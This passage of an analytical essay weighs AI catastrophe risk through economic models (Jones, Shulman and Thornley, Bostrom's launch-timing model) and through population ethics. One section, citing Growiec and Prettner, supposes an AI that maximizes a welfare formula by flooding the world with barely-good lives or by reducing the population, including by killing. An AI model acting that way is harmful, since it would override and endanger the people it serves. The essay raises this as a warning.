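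Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available.

| | Existing people only | Future people included |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending in the baseline, share of GDP a year | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| Extinction risk that remains | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Average best spending across simulations | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| Simulations where the best choice is to spend nothing | 33% | 15% |

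The simulations draw the risk from a range of 0% to 2%. Raising the upper limit to 10% increases the average to 20.7% even with no weight on future people, so the size of the risk matters at least as much as whose lives count.

### Why three times the value doesn't triple the spending

Jones describes the extra term as tripling the value at stake, yet spending less than doubles, mainly because of diminishing returns. Each additional 10% of GDP spent per year halves the remaining removable risk, so the first 10% removes 0.25 percentage points and the next 10% removes only 0.125. If the value at stake triples, people should keep spending until the removable risk is a third of what it was. That takes an extra 16% of GDP, whatever they were spending before.

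People also lose more utility from each dollar they give up as their consumption falls. With γ at 2, giving up one more dollar lowers utility 41% more when people already spend 15.8% of GDP on safety than when they spend nothing. With this effect included, strict tripling would raise the best share to about 27%. Jones's 29.5% fits a 3.7-fold increase, which would result if he reduces the value of existing lives by a quarter but leaves future lives at full value.

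### Are the spending figures too high?

The spending shares in Jones's March 2025 draft are hard to reconcile with the value of life he uses. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 per person at his consumption level. This spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

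Jones's equation appears to mix units. It measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts only one of the ten years of safety spending that people pay for. If it includes all ten years, then at a 1% risk the first dollar of spending is worth only 42 cents to existing people, and they should spend nothing. Counting future people as Jones does raises the best share to about 5%.

With this correction, the shares of 15.8% and 29.5% are right for a 10% risk, because ten times the risk offsets ten times the cost. Existing people should start spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. They should spend about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, which is a median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high.

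In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still concludes that, without counting future generations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is far above current spending. He may well be right, but only if the risk is several percent or can be reduced more cheaply than his baseline assumes.

A model that counts only existing people can also include their concern for one another. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses foreign aid budgets to estimate how much people will pay to save strangers who are already alive. Including this concern more than doubles the best level of spending from a selfish baseline of 1.8% of GDP.

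### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government could justify much more spending on catastrophic risks with the same cost-benefit analysis it uses for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.

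They propose a set of measures that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then runs as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives on average.
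- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion for them alone.

The weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. The benefits to existing Americans would equal the cost at 0.077 points, so there isn't much room for error. But the other assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, and with a more typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the cost.

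They are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's US GDP, which would lower the risk by only 0.005 points in Jones's baseline. Part of the difference is that they cover three dangers, and the first measures a government pays for are probably the cheapest. But they allow only about $10 billion for AI, so their calculation supports a modest AI safety budget better than it supports spending several percent of GDP.

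Shulman and Thornley also think that if losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would refuse. For example, in Jones's model, with the correction above and a 1% risk, counting 100 future people for each person alive would justify spending 49% of GDP every year for a decade.

They claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that also counts future people. This is plausible if cheap measures can remove most of the risk. The claim is false in the corrected version of Jones's model, where existing people would choose not to reduce the 1% risk, while a planner who counted 100 times as many future people would cut it to about 0.52%.

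### AI as risky surgery

Existing people have much more to gain if AI can also save their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play that game is safe, while everyone now alive will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. About 170,000 people die every day.

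Bostrom considers only existing people and explicitly leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any extinction risk below 97.1%. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

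This is the formula Jones uses for lower mortality when he counts lifetime utility, except that Bostrom doesn't discount. Discounting at 2% a year lowers the cutoff from 97% to 54%, and discounting at 3% lowers it to 44%. If AI also raises consumption growth from 2% to 10%, the cutoff with γ = 2 and 2% time preference is 57%, compared with 5.7% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. The possibility of much longer lives therefore does more to justify a large gamble than leaving out future generations does.

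### How long to wait

Bostrom's main question is when to launch. Safety research lowers the risk over time, but people die while they wait. If the risk is p and research reduces it at a proportional rate k, waiting slightly longer gains kp in the chance of success. It loses m₀(1 − p) through deaths, where m₀ is the death rate before AI, and the life people enjoy while waiting makes up for a small part of that loss, equal to the death rate after AI, m₁. The gain and the loss are equal when

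p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Launching becomes the better choice once the risk falls to this level.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Slow progress favors an early launch because waiting achieves little. Fast progress favors a short wait because the risk soon becomes small.

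In more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research advances fastest just after developers have a system they can study. He finds that the best plan is often to build such a system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as pushing development into military programs.

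The constant death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of short delays, though. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. The 2.5% rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. If risk falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should wait around a decade, even allowing for the rise in their death rate as they age, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

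Even with the actual death rate, existing people are less willing to wait than the other planners. Facing a 3% risk, they would delay a year only if that cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. When longer lives were not at stake, the per-capita planner would accept the same delay for a cut of only 0.14 points at γ = 2.

The best time to launch also differs among people alive today. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying would launch at a 48% risk if safety improved by 10% a year. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

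### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He is surprised that Bostrom leaves out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the case for protecting them. Bostrom states this limit, but Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets him argue for developing AI quickly and then disown the advice when challenged. Häggström fears that politicians and heads of AI companies will take the paper's numbers literally.

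Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient still makes the decision, and that analyzing the tradeoffs can inform that decision. He also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but treats it as one view in a "moral parliament" of theories. He says his earlier papers explored the interests of future generations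 in the same way.

Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that people alive today do care whether humanity continues, as when governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens and may leave future generations worse off through debt. A third participant cited a survey in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad.

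These replies justify studying the person-affecting view, but they don't show that Bostrom's calculation captures the interests of existing people. If parents want their grandchildren to have children, extinction defeats something they want, even on a view that counts only the parents. If each person values humanity's continued survival as much as F extra years of her own life, and AI changes that value only by risking extinction, Bostrom's cutoff falls to 1,360/(1,400 + F).

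| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 80 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |

Valuing one further lifetime for each person alive hardly changes the cutoff, because 80 years is small compared with 1,400. Only a very strong concern for later generations lowers it to levels that most people would probably find tolerable.

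### Why the same restriction supports both safety spending and large risks

Jones and Bostrom can both leave out future generations and still reach conclusions that seem opposed, because they ask different questions. Jones's spending study assumes that AI will arrive regardless and that people can spend money to make it safer. In Bostrom's model, people gain safety by waiting, and some of them die before they can get a technology that could have saved them.

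A person who could live for 1,400 years would accept more risk to get AI than someone who could gain only 20 years, and would also pay more to make it safe. Suppose the risk from launching AI starts at 50%, and extra spending could cut it by half each year instead of by a tenth. In Bostrom's model, the best delay before launch would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 3.4%, and life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to 1,230. Anyone persuaded by his argument for launching soon should therefore want to spend heavily on safety first.

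## Arguments for and against each way of adding up welfare

Choosing between total and per-capita welfare is a question for population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The argument for total welfare has three premises:

- Everyone's welfare counts equally, however many other people are alive.
- Adding a person whose life is worth living makes the world better.
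- Whether it is good to add a person doesn't depend on people the choice cannot affect, such as the long dead.

The economic models already depart from equal weight by discounting later years.

Many people doubt that extra good lives make the world better. Their view, which the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, is that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) argue against it in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* Suppose one policy would add a million people with barely good lives, and another would add a million with excellent lives. If both additions are neutral, both outcomes are as good as adding nobody, and so as good as each other. But the outcome with excellent lives is plainly better. The argument assumes that we can always compare two outcomes, and it leaves open how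 good a life has to be before adding it improves the world.

The third premise, which philosophers call separability, rules out averages. Tarsney and colleagues imagine an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child. If welfare is an average over everyone born in the same year, her decision should depend on how well people are doing in Egypt, whom she cannot know exist. With a few standard assumptions, separability implies that we should add up some function of each person's welfare, minus a fixed critical level for each person. Total welfare is the simplest such sum, with a critical level of zero and no extra priority for the worst off, but choosing it over the others takes a further argument.

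### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit objected that ranking populations by total welfare implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people with a yearly utility of 6 each have a total of 60 billion, the same as a trillion people at 0.06 each, so any more than a trillion people at 0.06 would have a higher total. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because all the extra people could be alive at once.

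A population that includes people who suffer can even rank higher on total welfare than one in which everyone lives well. Ten billion people at −6, together with slightly more than two trillion at 0.06, have a higher total than ten billion at 6. Arrhenius and colleagues call this the "Very Repugnant Conclusion" and think it is harder to accept than Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that other properties of a theory may prove decisive. They don't endorse total welfare, and they disagree about why the conclusion doesn't rule a theory out. Some think our intuitions are unreliable here, because nobody can picture a trillion people or because we imagine ourselves in the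 smaller population. Others doubt that "a life barely worth living" has a clear meaning.

In the economic models, utility reaches zero at about $100 a year when γ is 1, but at $5,700 when γ is 2. At the higher threshold, the population in the repugnant conclusion would be richer than many people who value their lives today. The conclusion can therefore look repugnant or fairly harmless, depending on where the model sets zero.

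Zuber and colleagues also point out that averaging leads to a similar result when some people will exist regardless of what we choose. Suppose there are 1,000 people with a welfare of zero. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to 0.990, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to 0.999, so averaging ranks the million barely good lives above the ten better ones.

Parfit himself later called it a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. That is a good reason not to treat the repugnant conclusion as a refutation of total welfare, but its implausibility is still evidence against total welfare, because the premises of the arguments for total welfare rest on intuitions too.

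Mogensen discusses a version of total welfare that avoids the conclusion by dividing welfare into higher and lower goods, where any gain in the higher goods outweighs any amount of the lower ones. But the models base the value of life on people's willingness to trade small risks of death for money, which requires putting both on a single scale.

### The case for per-capita welfare

A high average means that people in general are living well, whereas a high total could also come from an enormous number of people living badly. Grill thinks this is the main appeal of averaging. He also thinks the number of future people matters little in itself, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and humanity continues.

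Grill accepts that averaging is hard to defend for people who already exist. If we discovered that the world had twice as many people as we thought, helping one of them would not become half as valuable. But he finds this kind of halving acceptable for future people. He is willing to say that a trust fund set up now for someone who will be born in 2207 does half as much good if the population that year turns out to be double what we expected.

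This is strange, because the beneficiary gains just as much either way. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that averages badly capture the underlying intuition, which is that we have no duty to create happy people. An average counts a new life as an improvement if it is slightly above average and as a harm if it is slightly below, rather than treating ordinary good lives as neutral.

The most obvious objection to per-capita welfare is that it counts ten people and ten billion people as equally good if their standard of living is the same. Few people would be indifferent if they really faced that choice, and Grill partly concedes the point by requiring that there be "enough" people.

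Maximizing average welfare can also mean adding miserable people rather than happy ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people start with a welfare of 10 each. Adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to 99/11 = 9, but adding two people at 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 102/12 = 8.5. Mogensen recounts a related case of Parfit's in which most people live in torment, and having children who would suffer slightly less raises the average.

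### Which averages the objections affect

The table compares the momentary average used in economic models with Grill's average by year of birth and the average over all lives.

| Objection | Average at each moment | Average by year of birth | Average over all lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of people alive at once makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding miserable people can be better than adding happy ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
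| The early death of someone below average can be an improvement | Yes | No | No |
| The value of a new life depends on the distant past | No | No | Yes |
| A change that makes everyone worse off can be an improvement | Yes | Yes | No |
| A very long future of barely good lives can beat a shorter, excellent one | Yes | Yes | No |

The last objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. In Grill's illustration, a future in which humanity flourishes at a welfare of 1,000 for five million years would be as good as one in which it gets by at a welfare of 1 for five billion years. Grill accepts this because he values humanity's survival and thinks it should be possible to trade average welfare for it.

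Hurka's objection does not apply to the economic models once they discount future utility. At a time preference of 2% a year, a utility of 0.06 forever adds up to 3 units, the same as half a year at today's utility of 6, so no length of time can make up for such a low standard of living.

The measure economists use is open to more of these objections than either alternative. Switching to lifetime averages would remove the objection about early deaths.

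### What a powerful AI would do with each goal

Growiec and Prettner warn that these flaws could have real consequences if a very capable AI maximized either measure and could control the size of the population. An AI maximizing total welfare would create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. If it maximized per-capita welfare instead, it would keep the population small, by methods that could include "outright killing".

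Suppose output stays fixed at today's level and an AI chooses the population that maximizes total welfare. Adding one person raises total welfare by u(c), but her consumption comes from everyone else, which lowers their combined welfare by u′(c) × c. The AI stops adding people when the gain equals the loss, which is when v(c), the ratio of the two, equals 1.

| Curvature (γ) | Population, as a multiple of today's | Consumption per person | Utility per person |
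|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | $270 a year | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | $11,400 a year | 3.5 |

At γ = 2, the result is much less extreme than "barely worth living". But the rule v(c) = 1 doesn't depend on total output, so if output grew tenfold, the AI would create ten times as many people and nobody would get any richer.

An AI with a per-capita goal would do the opposite. Halving the population would double everyone else's consumption and raise utility from 6 to 6.5 at γ = 2. (Growiec and Prettner's own formulas, which use total consumption, would give the AI no reason to reduce the population.)

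Killing counts as an improvement only because the measure ignores the people who die. If the AI killed 1% of people at random and divided their consumption among the rest, the survivors' utility would rise by about 0.01 a year. A lifetime average would also count the loss to the dead, which is 1% of 6, or 0.06 a year. An AI that maximized lifetime averages would still have reason to reduce births, but usually not to kill.

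An AI could rank outcomes by total or per-capita welfare and still refuse to kill or coerce anyone. The danger comes from making either formula an AI's only goal, and the flaws in both are a good reason not to.

### When the planner cannot choose the population

In most of the models, population follows a path set in advance, which is the same with and without AI as long as humanity survives. The planner therefore cannot trade living standards for a larger population, remove people whose welfare is below average, or add miserable people. In these models, total welfare differs from per-capita welfare only in giving more weight to years when more people are alive.

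Extinction is the exception because it reduces the population to zero. The total planner's answer depends on assuming that good lives add value, and the per-capita planner's answer depends on scoring an empty world as zero. Both assumptions need a defense even if the planner has no other control over the population.

The flaws also return when AI changes births or deaths. A planner who maximizes total welfare will then risk extinction to add people, while one who uses average welfare in each year gives no weight to longer lives.

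Arrhenius and colleagues argue more generally that policymakers may not need to resolve population ethics, because the repugnant conclusion concerns populations of unlimited size and real policies affect a bounded number of people. They propose a theory that ranks populations by total welfare up to some limit, such as 10^58 people, and does not apply beyond it. This avoids the repugnant conclusion as philosophers formally state it. But a trillion people is far below the limit, so the theory would still rank slightly more than a trillion lives with welfare of 0.06 each above ten billion lives with welfare of 6 each.

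They are more persuasive when they point out that different theories often lead to the same policy. They suggest that maximizing either total or average welfare may favor ordinary economic development over projects aimed only at preventing extinction, because development also makes humanity safer. That example applies poorly to AI, because faster growth may itself be the danger. Still, the two planners in Jones's gamble agree whenever the risk is outside the narrow range between their cutoffs.

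### A population weight between 0 and 1

Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no ranking of populations by welfare alone can meet six requirements that each seem hard to reject. They include avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. Any compromise between total and per-capita welfare will therefore have some unwelcome result.

With a population weight ν, welfare in a given year is N^ν times average utility, or N^(ν−1) times total utility. Adding someone with utility w raises total utility by a fraction w/(N × average), and lowers the factor N^(ν−1) by a fraction of about (1 − ν)/N. The addition is an improvement if

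w > (1 − ν) × average utility.

At ν = 0.5, a new life has to be at least half as good as the average to avoid lowering social welfare. If the average is 6, the threshold is 3. The threshold is zero under total welfare and equals the average under per-capita welfare.

An intermediate weight makes both kinds of objection less severe without removing either. At ν = 0.5, lives at a welfare of 0.06 can still outweigh ten billion lives at 6, but it takes 100 trillion of them instead of one trillion. In the example with ten people at a welfare of 10, a planner with a weight of 0.5 would still rather add the miserable person than the two happy ones. With a weight above about 0.66, the planner would add the two happy people instead, though similar examples exist for every weight below 1.

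### A critical level

Another compromise subtracts a fixed amount, k, from each person's welfare and then adds up the results. A new life improves the world only if its welfare is above k. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, because a life barely worth living counts as a loss.

A positive critical level doesn't avoid the sadistic conclusion. If the critical level k is 2, adding one person at −5 lowers total value by 7 and adding ten people at 1 lowers it by 10, so the planner would rather create the person who suffers. Mogensen notes that a positive critical level would also imply that most animal lives make the world worse, even if the animals were better off alive. The same would be true of digital minds that exist for only minutes or hours, if the critical level applies to a whole life.

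A critical level can greatly reduce the cost of extinction. Suppose everyone has a yearly utility of 6. On the benchmark figures, extinction costs the total planner 100 years of present welfare, of which about 22 belong to people already alive and 78 to people not yet born. The critical level applies only to the 78, because people already alive exist whatever happens. Measuring k per year of life, the cost is

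22 + 78 × (6 − k)/6.

| Critical level (k) | Cost of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years |
| 3 | 61 |
| 5 | 35 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 9 |

At k = 6, future lives as good as today's add nothing, so only the loss to existing people counts against extinction. If k is above about 7.7, the planner would prefer extinction, even though everyone would have had a life worth living.

The critical level also makes the total planner more willing to gamble. At γ = 2, a critical level of 3 raises the cutoff for a one-off risk from 3.5% to 5.3%, above the per-capita planner's 4.9%. At the same γ, a utility of 3 corresponds to consumption of $10,000 a year. Adopting this level implies that creating people who live on less than that, as a great many people do today, makes the world worse.

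### Averaging over theories

A planner who isn't sure which theory is right could give each one a probability and choose the action with the highest expected moral value. This is difficult because, as Arrhenius and colleagues note, the theories measure value on different scales.

In Jones's gamble with γ = 2 and a 4% risk of extinction, using the AI raises expected per-capita welfare by 3 units from 325, but lowers total welfare, divided by the number of people now alive, by 3.4 units from 667. A planner who thinks the two theories are equally likely and averages the two changes finds a loss of 0.2 units, and so decides not to use the AI.

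Suppose the planner sets the value of the future without AI at 100 under both theories. The per-capita gain is then 0.9 and the total loss is 0.5, so the average is a gain of 0.2 and the planner goes ahead. If the planner instead counts total welfare for all 8.2 billion people, the loss becomes 28 billion units, while the per-capita gain is 3. Total welfare then almost entirely determines the result, even if the planner thinks that theory is very unlikely to be right.

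Neither theory determines which scale to use. Averaging over theories is therefore most reliable when both recommend the same action, which is when the planner needs it least. Bostrom's "moral parliament" avoids a common scale by having delegates for each theory bargain, but the outcome would depend on the bargaining rules.

### What people think about population size

Surveys suggest that most people care about both total and average welfare. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who tended to prefer populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare. They leaned further toward the total when asked to reflect. They also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than neutral.

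Some participants even accepted a sadistic implication of averaging. When they compared specific populations, they tended to think it better to add suffering people to a world where everyone else suffered more. But when the researchers asked about the same idea in general terms, the average rating was 3.31 on a scale where 1 is very bad and 4 is neutral, according to Mogensen, who worked on the study. People's judgments about averages seem to depend heavily on how the choice is presented.

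Stijn Bruers raised a similar concern in an evaluation for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Bruers had only weak confidence that people really reject neutrality, because their answers may depend on which populations they can choose between. The surveys are reasonable evidence that neither pure theory matches common opinion, but weak evidence for any particular population weight.

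### What governments and climate economists use

Broome observes that policymakers almost always ignore the effect of their policies on population size. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, such as the road-safety method that Shulman and Thornley apply to catastrophes, adds up benefits over everyone affected, so saving 200 lives is worth twice as much as saving 100. This resembles total welfare, but cost-benefit analysis usually gives no value to creating people, so governments' use of it doesn't show that they endorse either measure.

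Climate economists have had to be more explicit, because their models compare costs now with benefits to larger populations later. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, report that all the leading cost-benefit climate models maximize total welfare. They ran one of these models, William Nordhaus's DICE, with both measures and calculated the best carbon price under the UN's high and low population projections.

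The best carbon price in 2025 was 85% higher with the high population projection than with the low one under total welfare, but only 5% higher under per-capita welfare. More people produce more emissions under both measures, but damage counts as worse for affecting more people only under total welfare. Scovronick and colleagues found that, under total welfare, switching between the two projections had about the same effect as changing the rate of time preference from 0.1% to 1.5%. Economists have argued about that range of time preference for years but have paid much less attention to how they count population.

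The model took each population projection as given, so the planner never had to choose how many people should live. Scovronick and colleagues then compared the projections themselves, setting welfare under the UN's medium projection at 100:

| Measure | High population | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Per-capita welfare | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |

Per-capita welfare slightly favors a smaller population, because people are a little better off on average. Total welfare strongly favors a larger one, despite the extra climate damage. Some climate researchers recommend slower population growth to reduce emissions, but Scovronick and colleagues point out that the standard models don't support this advice unless slower growth has other large benefits. In the model, slower growth would save tens of billions of dollars a year in near-term climate costs under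 total welfare, but the welfare lost by having fewer people would be far greater. Under per-capita welfare, the savings would come much later, but the smaller population would still be better.
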